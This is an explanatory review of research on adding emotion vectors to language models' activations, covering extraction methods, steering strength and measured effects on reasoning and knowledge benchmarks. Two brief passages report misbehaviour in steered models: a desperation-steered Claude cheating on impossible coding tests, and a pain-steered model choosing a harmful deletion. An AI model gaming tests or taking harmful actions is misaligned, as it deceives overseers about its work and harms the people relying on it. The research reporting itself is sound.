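# Emotion steering and accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tasks in language models

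## Emotion vectors, steering and benchmark accuracy

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its trained weights or the prompt. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers associated with some concept, to the model's activations, which are its internal numbers. When the concept is an emotion, the text tends to take on that emotion's tone. Researchers know much less about whether a model steered towards joy, fear or anger still does arithmetic correctly, and whether any change in its scores comes from the emotion or merely from altering the activations.

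To test whether emotion steering affects accuracy, researchers compare a model's share of correct answers on a few hundred problems with and without an emotion vector added to the model's activations at every token. For example, a problem might ask how many bags a baker fills if he makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them and packs the rest in bags of four. The unsteered model writes that 12 rolls remain and that they fill 3 bags. With a vector for joy added, the wording may become cheerful. The model may still answer 3, or it may answer 4, or it may write exclamations until it reaches its length limit without giving a number.

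The closest published experiment is in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which steered Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on logic, coding and mathematics problems. The main runs used no random sampling, so any difference between two runs on the same question comes from the steering. The steering vectors represent pleasantness, excitement or a sense of control in general, rather than joy specifically.

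### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which passes through the layers in order. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model with 4 billion parameters, in which the residual stream holds 2,560 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers.

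Each layer of the model adds its output to a running vector of activations, so researchers can steer the model by adding a vector of their own. A vector added after one layer reaches all the layers above it, and it reaches later tokens through attention. The method assumes that a concept such as joy corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's activation space. An emotion vector is an estimate of that direction, and researchers commonly compute it in one of three ways.

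### Three ways of obtaining an emotion vector

Difference of means is the simplest. The researcher runs joyful texts and neutral texts through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v_joy = mean(h over joyful texts) − mean(h over neutral texts)

where h is the residual-stream vector. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did this with GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 text samples with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral class. They kept only samples with a single label and read the stream at the last token. At the other extreme, a method called Activation Addition uses one pair of prompts and no averaging at all, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

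A linear probe is a classifier that learns one weight for each number in the residual stream, so that the weighted sum separates joyful from neutral texts as well as possible. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers these weights as a steering vector. Weights that detect joy well sometimes steer poorly. *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates steering in image models, notes that classifier weights can filter a signal rather than represent it. Suppose one number in the stream rises with both joy and sentence length, while a second rises only with length. The best classifier gives the first a positive weight and the second a negative one, so that length cancels out. Adding these weights to the stream then lowers the second number, even though joy has no effect on it. A difference of means avoids this if the two groups of texts have the same average length.

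Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features from the model's activations in general instead of starting from an emotion. An SAE is an auxiliary network that represents each residual-stream vector as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the vector from them. Each feature has its own direction in the stream. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes the mean-difference vector as capturing the average shift that accompanies a behaviour, and the SAE as supplying many candidate directions from which the researcher must choose.

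Sun, Li and colleagues selected SAE features by running pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels. They took the 50 features whose activation changed most and kept those that behaved consistently across pairs. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, their steering vector amounts to a weighted sum of the chosen features' directions. The prompts contained the emotional labels, so some of the features may respond to emotion words more than to emotion.

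### Anthropic's recipe

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extracted emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They deliberately left out the emotion word, and most later work copies their method.

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had the model write short stories about a character with each emotion: 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, hence 1,200 stories per emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensation had to carry the feeling.
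3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all stories for that emotion.
4. They subtracted the mean across emotions. What all the stories share, such as being short fiction about a person in a predicament, drops out.
5. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions along which those activations varied (enough of them to explain half the variance) and removed these from each emotion vector.

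In symbols, if u is an emotion's vector after step 4 and p₁ to p_K are the neutral directions, each of length 1, the final vector is

v = u − (u·p₁)p₁ − … − (u·p_K)p_K

The group reports that its qualitative findings also hold without step 5. It mostly uses a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The vectors respond to any character's emotion, including the user's. The group acknowledges that some quirks of the story collection probably remain in the vectors, and it does not claim that the model feels anything.

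Anthropic's method for computing emotion vectors uses only averages and projections, but secondary accounts sometimes describe it incorrectly. For example, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) attributes the vectors to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

Because of step 4, two papers can both report "steering with joy" but use noticeably different directions. Anthropic's vector represents joy relative to the average emotion. The vector of Sun, Yan and colleagues represents joy relative to neutral text, so it also contains whatever joy shares with grief and rage, including the fact that the text is emotional.

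### Strength

The steering formula is

h′ = h + βv/‖v‖

where h is the residual-stream vector before the intervention and h′ the vector after it. Dividing v by its own length ‖v‖ leaves a pure direction, and β sets how far to push. The value of β means little by itself, because typical lengths of h differ between models and between layers. A more useful number is the relative strength s = β/‖h‖, the push as a fraction of the stream's own length.

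If ‖h‖ is 50 and β is 10, s is 0.2. Adding an emotion vector at right angles to h then gives a vector of length √(50² + 10²), or about 51, which is 2% longer than h and turned about 11° from it. In a model where ‖h‖ is 200, the same β gives an s of 0.05 and a turn of only 3°. At s = 0.5, the turn is about 27°. Above some strength, which varies with the model, the generated text becomes incoherent.

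Even relative steering strengths may not be comparable between papers. Sofroniew and colleagues scale by the average vector length at a layer across a large dataset, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scale by the length of each token's own vector. If the average is 50, a strength of 0.2 under the first method adds a vector of length 10, which is a strength of 0.4 under the second method for a token whose vector has length 25.

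The effect of a given steering strength also depends on how many layers it is applied to. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues inject at one layer and put the useful range at roughly 0.3 or below. Jeong injects at every layer, with strengths between 0.005 and 0.05. Thirty injections of 0.02 in the same direction could add up to 0.6 of the residual stream's length if no layer undid them. A strength figure is therefore of little use without the layers and tokens it applies to.

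### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

If a residual-stream vector has a component of 4 along the joy direction, adding joy with β = 10 raises that component to 14, and subtracting joy with the same β lowers it to −6. Projecting joy out sets the component to exactly 0, whatever its starting value. This is the same operation that Anthropic applied to its emotion vectors in step 5, but applied to the residual stream during the run. Projection has no strength to tune, and it does nothing to a token whose joy component is already 0. A loss of accuracy under projection would therefore suggest that the model was using the joy direction, whereas a loss under subtraction could simply be the result of pushing activations outside their usual range.

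Subtracting the "happy" vector is different from adding the "sad" vector, because the two do not point in exactly opposite directions, which would require a cosine similarity of −1. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at which words each vector makes more or less likely when passed straight to the model's output stage. Adding "sad" favours word fragments related to mourning, grief, tears and loneliness. Subtracting "happy" would favour the words that "happy" suppresses most, which include "silence", "anger", "angry" and a swear word, so the effect looks more like hostility than sorrow.

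The measured angles support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic reports negative similarity between joy and sadness. In the cybersecurity model, the similarity between "optimistic" and "upset" reaches −0.83, which still leaves the reversed "optimistic" vector about 34° from "upset". Jeong found no negative similarity between opposites in any small model he tested, and the lowest value for happy and sad was +0.32. He suspects that activations in these models lie in a narrow cone. His baseline probably contributes too, because subtracting a neutral average leaves a shared "emotional text" component in every vector. Subtracting the mean across emotions, as Anthropic does, forces the vectors to sum to zero, so some must oppose others. The cybersecurity model is also small, and it does show opposites with Anthropic's method.

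Steering can also work much better for some emotions than for others. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards happiness or surprise produced the intended emotion more than 92% of the time, while steering towards anger, sadness, fear or disgust did so less than 5% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to safety training, which is a guess. If a "sadness" vector left such a model's accuracy unchanged, that would be little evidence about the effect of sadness, since the vector may not have produced it.

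### Valence, arousal and dominance

Many studies steer models along scales instead of toward named emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, cite the psychologist Albert Mehrabian for the three-part scheme and treat James Russell's circumplex, which uses only valence and arousal, as a variant of it. Dominance separates emotions that have similar valence and arousal. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, but an angry person typically feels more in control than a frightened one.

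Emotion vectors in language models match human ratings of valence (pleasantness) well but match arousal ratings less reliably, so an "arousal vector" deserves more suspicion than a "valence vector". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlates at 0.81 with human valence ratings. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with nine stories per emotion and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 at the best layers of two open models. For arousal, the correlation in Claude is 0.66. In the open models it was at most 0.21 with stories written by one model and between 0.41 and 0.45 with stories written by the other, so the choice of stories alone can more than double it.

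The scales do not move independently either. When Sun, Yan and colleagues pushed text towards either end of the valence scale, an automatic rater also scored it higher on arousal, by 0.49 points on a five-point scale for pleasant text and 0.22 for unpleasant text. Sun, Li and colleagues introduce the three scales as mutually independent but acknowledge in their conclusion that this is not strictly true. A change in accuracy credited to valence may therefore be partly due to arousal. The scales also leave a lot out, since the two main axes account for 41% of the variation among Claude's emotion vectors.

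### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in this literature.

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems like the one about the rolls. The scorer compares the final number with the key.
- MATH contains 12,500 harder problems from school mathematics competitions. Again only the final answer counts.
- LogiQA asks multiple-choice questions about short passages that call for deduction, and accuracy is the share of correct options.
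- HumanEval sets 164 small programming tasks in Python. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests, and pass@1 is the share that pass on the first attempt.
- MMLU asks four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine, and leans more on knowledge than on reasoning. Guessing scores 25%.

The measured damage from steering depends partly on how the model answers. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) tests a vector for positive against negative sentiment. It has the model write out its GSM8K solutions but reads MMLU answers from a single pass, and it describes the MMLU measure as "dose-blind". This is probably because the vector has 200 chances to cause an error in a 200-token solution, where early errors carry forward, but only one chance in a single pass.

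The same work uses only about 200 GSM8K problems per measurement. At 60% accuracy, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way, and it is slightly larger for HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. Comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same questions reduces this error, but a difference of two or three points on a set that small is still weak evidence.

A model can also pass a test without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more often on coding tasks with impossible requirements.

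### Three readings of a lower score

Suppose a model scores 60% without steering and 52% with the joy vector. Emotion may have impaired its reasoning. Perhaps joyful text contains less checking and more early confidence, so a model steered to write joyfully skips a step. If so, different emotions should lower accuracy by different amounts, and emotion vectors should lower it more than vectors unrelated to emotion.

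Any vector might equally have caused the drop in accuracy. The layers after the injection point receive activations unlike those they met in training, and this general disruption impairs their calculations whatever the vector represents. A researcher therefore can't attribute the drop to joy without also testing a comparison vector, such as a random direction or an unrelated concept, injected at the same layers, tokens and relative strength. If the joy vector lowers accuracy by 8 points and the comparison vector lowers it by 6, the emotion-specific loss is 2 points. Sun, Yan and colleagues ran controls of this kind in their work on refusals, using nine pairs of random directions.

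Accuracy may also have fallen because more answers became unreadable. Sun, Li and colleagues separately report the valid-answer rate, which is how often the model produces an answer within the length limit that the scorer can parse. When unreadable answers count as wrong, overall accuracy equals the valid-answer rate multiplied by the accuracy among valid answers. If the model was right on 62.5% of its valid answers throughout, a fall in the valid-answer rate from 96% to 83% would produce the whole drop from 60% to 52%. Some answers are hard to classify as either unreadable or wrong. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), steering towards negative emotions garbled names in factual answers, such as "Alexander Bonniweeper" for Alexander Graham Bell. A scorer marks that as an error of knowledge, though the first name suggests that the model had identified the right person.

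## Accuracy changes measured when emotion vectors are added or subtracted

In the most direct test so far, mild steering towards pleasantness or excitement raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3% to 5% of its unsteered level, and strong steering lowered it by far more. Sun, Li and colleagues ran this test with a method they call E-STEER. Most other scores come from secondary tests in studies of other topics, such as refusals, pain or economic choices. These tests cover factual questions, mathematics and computer security, and their steering strengths are hard to compare.

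### How E-STEER applies an emotion

E-STEER acts only at the output of layer 17, where the researchers attached a sparse autoencoder. They used separate sets of the autoencoder's features for the valence, arousal and dominance scales, and chose them with the paired prompts described earlier. A number between −10 and 10 sets how far E-STEER pushes the model along each scale. At 0 the model runs unsteered, which the researchers call the neutral state.

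The injection formula is

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · (δ/δ_max) · d/‖d‖

where d is the direction for the scale, δ the setting, δ_max the largest setting and α an overall multiplier. The factor ‖h‖ ties the push to the length of each token's own vector. The researchers included it because the same fixed push could destabilise the output in one task and do almost nothing in another.

The relative strength defined earlier is therefore s = αδ/δ_max. If δ_max is 10, a setting of +3 gives s = 0.3α. With α = 1, s is 0.3, about the most that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider useful when they inject at one layer. With α = 0.1, s is 0.03, which is very weak steering. Sun, Li and colleagues do not give a value for α, so nobody can compare their steering strengths with those in other studies.

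The printed formula also seems to contain a slip. The researchers define d as the change in the autoencoder's output when the chosen features shift by δ, so d already reverses when δ is negative. Multiplying d by δ/δ_max reverses it again, which means the printed formula would add the same vector at −3 and +3. The reported results differ between negative and positive settings, so the code presumably differs from the formula.

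There is reasonable evidence that the steering produces the intended tone. When the steered model continued short stories, an automatic rater's scores for the text correlated with the target settings at 0.98 for valence and arousal and 0.92 for dominance. On text with known ratings, though, the rater's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.85 for valence but only 0.55 for arousal and 0.51 for dominance, so the evidence is weaker for those two. The check also used stories, and a setting of +3 that makes a story cheerful may not have the same effect on a proof.

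### Scores on logic, code and mathematics

The main tests used LogiQA 2.0, HumanEval and MATH. From each benchmark the researchers drew a subset in proportion to criteria such as difficulty.

On all three scales, accuracy followed an inverted U. It was highest at a moderate setting and fell towards both ends.

- On valence, the peak lay on the pleasant side, with an average gain of 3.4% over neutral.
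- On arousal, the peak was at +3, a moderately excited state, with a gain of 4.7%.
- On dominance, the peak depended on the task. Easier tasks did best at −6, a fairly powerless state, while quantitative and scientific problems did best at +3. The researchers put the overall improvement at up to 14.5%.

These percentages appear to be relative changes, since the researchers describe a rise from 57.5% to 60.7% elsewhere in the paper as an improvement of 5.6%. For a model that scores 57.5% without steering, a gain of 3.4% is 2.0 percentage points, 4.7% is 2.7 points and 14.5% is 8.3 points. Each figure also compares neutral with whichever setting scored best, which makes the gain look larger.

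The losses at the extremes are larger, but the researchers report them only indirectly, as the highest accuracy along a scale minus the lowest, divided by the average. For valence, this spread is 71.2%. Because the average can't be lower than the lowest score, the worst setting scored no more than 58% of the best one. If the best was 3.4% above neutral, the worst setting lost at least 40% of the model's normal accuracy.

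For LogiQA alone, the spread in accuracy along valence was 34.1%. With a best score of about 60.7%, the lowest would be at most 45%, which is at least 12 points below neutral. Accuracy on code and mathematics presumably varied more, if 71.2% is an average over the three benchmarks. Accuracy varied less along the other two scales; the researchers write that variability "decreases by 17.8%" for arousal and by 25.6% for dominance. If they mean relative change, the spread is 59% for arousal and 53% for dominance. If they mean percentage points, it is 53% for arousal and 46% for dominance.

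On LogiQA, the best valence setting raises accuracy by about 3 points, while the worst lowers it by at least 12. Some of that loss may come from answers the scorer could not read, because the valid-answer rate was 33.1% higher at positive valence than at negative valence.

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) found an inverted U in mathematics accuracy when steering with a random vector. Accuracy was 64% without steering and about 15% at the strongest dose in either direction. An inverted U by itself therefore doesn't show that emotion caused the change in accuracy.

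### Does the best setting depend on difficulty?

Sun, Li and colleagues argue that higher valence and lower dominance help on simple tasks, lower valence and higher dominance help on difficult ones, and moderately high arousal helps on both. They suggest that steering a model towards low dominance makes it check its work repeatedly, which helps on easy problems but introduces errors on hard ones.

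I would not lean on this argument's evidence as it stands.

The three benchmarks differ in subject, answer format and difficulty, so any of these could explain a shift between them. Comparing the five difficulty levels within MATH would separate difficulty from subject. The two descriptions of valence don't quite match. In one, the best setting moves towards neutral as tasks get harder, while in the other, hard tasks benefit from low valence.

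Sun, Li and colleagues don't report the number of questions in each subset or any confidence intervals. Even on the full HumanEval set, if the model normally solves 80% of the tasks, a gain of 3.4% amounts to only four or five more correct programs.

### Repeats on other data and another model

The researchers repeated the experiment in three ways, first with different benchmarks: ProntoQA for logic, MBPP+ for short Python programs and PHYBench for physics. Accuracy was on average 10.0% higher at positive valence than at negative. This supports the claim that unpleasant settings harm accuracy more than pleasant ones, but it doesn't show whether pleasant settings improve accuracy compared with no steering.

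Next they turned on random sampling, so the model could answer the same question differently each run. On the logic task, accuracy rose from 57.5% at neutral to 60.7% at valence +3 and +6.

The final tests used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, with the autoencoder attached at layer 11. Logic accuracy rose 2.6 points, from 54.5% at neutral to 57.1% at valence +3. Output became unstable at −9 and +9 on valence and dominance.

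Two models from different companies did best on logic at the same mildly pleasant setting, which is some evidence of a real effect. But each gain is about 3 points on a test set of unknown size, and the researchers chose the logic task as their example both times.

### Agents that work in several steps

Steering had larger effects on an agent, a system that calls the model repeatedly to complete one task. Sun, Li and colleagues built their agent from a planner, a decider that judges plans and picks the final answer, and an executor that carries out the steps. They tested it on a mixture of science problems, HotpotQA questions (which require combining facts from several documents), and general-assistant tasks from GAIA.

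Overall success again followed an inverted U on each scale. The best settings were −3 for valence (16.0% above neutral), +3 for arousal (16.7%) and +3 for dominance (28.0%). The spread along valence was 145.2% of the average. These figures imply that the worst valence setting had less than half the neutral success rate.

The planner and decider accounted for most of the change. At valence −3 the planner produced valid plans 33.2% more often than at neutral, and at arousal +3 the decider triggered replanning 46.0% less often. The executor, which mostly calls tools, changed least.

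The agent performed best at a slightly unpleasant setting, but a slightly pleasant one was best for single questions. The researchers explain this by comparing agent tasks to difficult questions. Alternatively, the best setting may vary from test to test because the differences near the peak are small.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues steered their cybersecurity model with emotion vectors while it attempted security challenges, and ran each of the leading vectors ten times. "Calm" raised the score by 2.1 points, "desperate" by 2.0 and "serene" by 1.6. Calm and desperate gave almost the same gain even though they point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.41. "Patient" gained only 0.4 points, 1.7 fewer than calm, despite a similarity of 0.86 to it. A gain of 2 points is therefore weak evidence about which emotion helps.

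The same experiments include a rare test of subtraction. Subtracting the "grief-stricken" vector at a relative strength of 0.2 lowered the average score, with the agent completing fewer subtasks on seventeen challenges and more on eight. The average does not show that the agent also solved different subtasks. The losses were mostly on subtasks that the unsteered agent solves fairly often, and the gains mostly on ones it rarely solves. The agent also reached one challenge, FlecksOfGold, that the unsteered, calm and desperate agents had all missed in ten runs each.

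### Mathematics at low doses

Sun, Yan and colleagues tested whether their arousal vector reduced a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. At strengths up to 0.10 in either direction, accuracy stayed within 1% of the unsteered score. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, accuracy stayed within 2% at strengths up to 0.20.

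In their account, this is because the vector mainly makes emotional words more or less likely, and a mathematical solution consists mostly of neutral, technical words. That would explain why weak steering does no harm, but they report the vector's effect on refusals at a strength of 0.30, three times the highest strength at which they report that mathematical accuracy holds. A user who wants that effect on refusals can't assume that mathematical accuracy will hold too.

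### Factual questions

A model can get facts wrong because it fails to recall them or because it goes along with a user's mistake. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested for the second problem, which they call adversarial factuality, by checking whether a model corrects false premises in questions. Steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, towards either joy or anger made it less likely to correct them.

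The researchers tried to exclude doses that simply break the model. They had GPT-4o rate the fluency of steered text from 1 to 5 and kept only methods that averaged at least 4. In one setting that passed, injecting a vector at layers 16 and 17 with a strength of 5 lowered fluency from 5.0 to 4.3 and coherence from 4.7 to 3.9. One vector injected at every layer lowered fluency to 2.4 and coherence to 1.7. Even the accepted doses therefore did some general damage to the output, and the researchers did not use a matched random vector to separate that damage from the effect of emotion.

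In their examples, the angry and joyful models both contradicted a false premise but then got the facts wrong, which is a different problem from the one the test is meant to measure. One question had the false premise that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak developed Google. The angry model rejected this, but then named one of the real founders as "Larry Mullen" and insulted the other instead of naming him. Another question had the false premise that Apple made the first smartphone, and the joyful model instead credited a Motorola product that does not exist.

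Part of the measured drop may also come from the scoring. The benchmark uses other language models to judge these answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that these judges sometimes miss a correct answer when the text around it is highly emotional. Automatic scripts also mark a model down if it adds an outburst to a yes-or-no answer.

Three more truthfulness tests in the benchmark measure resistance to misinformation, detection of made-up answers, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The appendix charts the results for joy, anger, sadness and fear, but the discussion gives no figures for them and highlights only the false-premise result.

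Steering affected factual recall less in another study. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a vector for pain, which they distinguish from fear, sadness and general unpleasantness. They tested Qwen 2.5 32B on 200 short factual questions from PopQA. The model answered 137 correctly without steering, 138 with the pain vector and 138 with a random vector of the same length.

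When the researchers made a model steered with the pain vector press one of two buttons, a harmful deletion or a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Steering can evidently change a model's choices drastically without affecting its recall of simple facts. But the recall test had only 200 short-answer questions, so it could have missed a loss of a few points.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a smaller model, longer answers and questions that require disagreeing with the user. Any of these could explain why the two studies' results differ, so the studies don't contradict each other.

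### Consistency of choice

Some tasks have no correct answer, but a model can still answer them inconsistently. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether steered models obey four axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness: the model can compare any two options, and its choice does not depend on the order in which they appear.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
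- Continuity: as the chance of winning a gamble rises, it switches from the safe option to the gamble once and does not switch back.
- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to two gambles does not change which one it prefers.

The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They injected vectors for anger, joy, sadness and fear at layers 25 and 26, at five strengths from 25 to 45. Averaged over the four emotions, consistency fell modestly, and it fell further at higher strengths. Prompts that told the model to act out an emotion also lowered consistency.

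This is not a loss of accuracy in the usual sense, because a model that always preferred less money to more would pass the transitivity test. The continuity and independence tests are the closest to an ordinary benchmark, because their prompts tell the model to maximise its money.

Further tests offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble without stating a goal. The unsteered model switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. A fear vector moved the model towards the sure sum and an anger vector moved it towards the gamble, but in both cases it still gambled more often as the payoff improved. Scoring the higher average payoff as correct would count some of these choices as errors, even though a more cautious model has changed its preferences and may have calculated the payoffs correctly.

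At high strength, steering can also disrupt the reasoning. In one example, the larger Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow while steered with a fear vector at strength 100. It wrote that it was shaking, repeated the instruction to choose one option, and became inconsistent about whether the task was to pick the better or the worse one. It then chose the $100. Because that is a legitimate preference, the final answer alone does not show the confusion.

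### The scores side by side

Few studies of emotion steering report scores on standard mathematics and knowledge tests. Jeong followed up Anthropic's work with nine small models and checked the steering by how much it raised the target emotion's own activation, which tests the vector but not the model's competence. Only *Steering Under Compression* uses MMLU, as a secondary measure.

The table lists the main results for vectors that represent an emotion, an affective scale or pain. The baseline column reads "unsteered" where a study's result is a change from the unsteered model.

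| Study | Model | Task | Baseline | Steered score | Comparison vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Logic, with sampling | 57.5% | 60.7% at valence +3 and +6 | Random autoencoder features, in a separate LogiQA check |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Logic | 54.5% | 57.1% at valence +3 | None reported |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | Agent | HotpotQA, science problems and GAIA | Unsteered | 16.0% higher (relative) at valence −3 | None reported |
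| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Cybersecurity model, 4 billion parameters | Security challenges, ten runs | Unsteered | Calm +2.1 points, desperate +2.0, serene +1.6 | Other emotion vectors |
| Sun, Yan and colleagues | Llama | MATH-500 | Unsteered | Within 1% at arousal strengths up to 0.10 | None reported for this test |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correcting false premises | Unsteered | Lower with joy and with anger | No matched vector |
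| Tagliabue and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | PopQA, 200 questions | 68.5% | 69% with the pain vector | Random vector, 69% |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Consistency of choice (not accuracy) | Unsteered | Modestly lower, falling with strength | None; emotion prompts instead |

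## How any strong off-task vector disrupts a model

Most of the losses in the previous section come from tests without a matched comparison vector, so general disruption could account for some or all of them. A vector for joy, Paris or legal jargon is irrelevant to an arithmetic word problem, but adding it can still change the model's answer, because the layers that do the arithmetic read the same residual stream that the vector alters.

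### How the damage happens

A layer reads the residual stream largely by taking dot products. For example, a unit in a later layer might take the dot product of the stream with a weight vector w of length 1 and switch on when the result exceeds 2. In the baker problem the result is 3, so the unit switches on and contributes to the subtraction. If the researcher adds a joy vector of length 10 whose cosine with w is −0.2, the result changes by 10 × (−0.2) = −2, which brings it down to 1, and the unit stays off. Joy has nothing to do with subtraction, but the joy vector overlaps slightly with w. Researchers commonly assume that models store more concepts than the stream has dimensions, which would make some overlap unavoidable.

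The vector also weakens signals that it doesn't overlap with. Most models rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. A vector at right angles to the stream and half as long makes the stream 12% longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything already there by about 11%. If the vector is a fifth as long as the stream, the shrinkage is only 2%.

The shift persists because the vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Most steering methods also add the vector again at every token, so when a model writes out a solution, the steering alters both its representation of the problem and its processing of each new token.

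The risk of error grows with the length of a solution because each token is another chance to make a mistake. If steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of an error that would ruin the answer if left uncorrected, a 200-token solution has an 82% chance of containing no such errors (0.999²⁰⁰). If the chance per token is 0.5%, that figure falls to 37%. A one-token answer would have a more than 99% chance of avoiding an error in both cases. Models sometimes notice and correct their errors, so real losses may be smaller.

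A strong vector can also push activations outside their range in training. If the joy component of the residual stream ran from −2 to 6 in training text, adding 10 moves it to between 8 and 16, a range the later layers were never trained to handle. Steering also adds joy at digits, brackets and full stops, where few joyful texts would have it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) acknowledges that adding vectors may produce extreme or "ungrammatical" internal states for the model.

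### Small pushes and sudden jumps

The damage a vector does is not necessarily proportional to its length. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel gradually moved GPT-2's activations from those of one prompt to those of another and found that the output changed unevenly along the way. That September, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues extended the work to newer models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*.

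They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". At the last token, they replaced the residual stream after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations. As the blend moved from one prompt to the other, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable regions. When the two endings meant nearly the same thing, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a fairly even rate, which they take as a sign that both prompts lie in one region.

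The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

If steering behaves the same way, accuracy should stay steady up to some steering strength and then fall quickly. The evidence for this is indirect. Janiak and colleagues changed one token's activation in an early layer, moving it between two activations the model itself had produced, whereas emotion steering usually adds a vector to every token in a later layer. When they repeated the test after the seventh layer of a small Qwen model, the jump was still there but smoother.

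One emotion result does fit the pattern. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues injected an emotion vector into every layer of their Llama model, fluency fell from 5.0 to 4.5 out of 5 at a strength of 0.55, and to the 2.4 mentioned earlier at 0.80. The last third of the increase in strength therefore caused most of the drop. But two strengths are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and fluency is only a rough guide to accuracy.

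### Why direction matters

Two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a random vector of length 1 has squared entries that average 1/4,096, because they add up to 1. A typical entry is therefore 1/64 in size. The vector's cosine with any direction chosen in advance is also typically 1/64 in size, because the axes can be rotated so that this direction becomes the first axis and the cosine becomes the first entry.

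A random vector of length 10 therefore changes the reading of the unit in the baker example by about 10/64, or 0.16, whereas the joy vector changed it by 2. The reading stays close to 3, and the unit still switches on.

A random vector shifts thousands of such readings slightly, so its total effect depends on how many directions matter to the later layers. If, for illustration, those layers responded to only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, about 10% of a random vector's squared length, or 31% of its length, would fall within those dimensions. A vector computed from the model's own activations might lie mostly within them, in which case the random vector would have to be about three times as long to cause the same disturbance.

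In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared the effects of meaningful and random directions. They rotated the residual stream towards a chosen direction at an early layer, without changing its length, and measured how far the stream moved near the top of the model. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for gender and wealth moved it further than random directions did. At every angle, the meaningful direction had the larger effect on at least 63% of the 30 test prompts. Sensitivity, measured by the change in next-token probabilities, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions.

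They then tested whether a mixture of two meaningful directions has less effect than either one alone. Their formula for the point at which the output starts to change substantially is

(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of push along the two directions, and a and b are the amounts that would be enough on their own. If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters once each direction has its own scale. If p is above 2, splitting the push between two directions weakens it.

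The median p was 2.30 for pairs of meaningful directions and 2.02 for pairs of random ones. At 2.30, an even mixture of two directions must be about 5% larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect. If the formula extended to many equally sensitive directions, an even mixture of 100 would have to be about 35% larger. A random vector is effectively a mixture of many concepts, which may partly explain why it disturbs the model less.

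The pattern held in six models. The researchers interpret it as error correction, in which the model responds to genuine concepts and suppresses noise. They acknowledge that the flat response to small pushes could instead be a more general robustness that the model learned, or that the layers could be returning unusual activations to the normal range.

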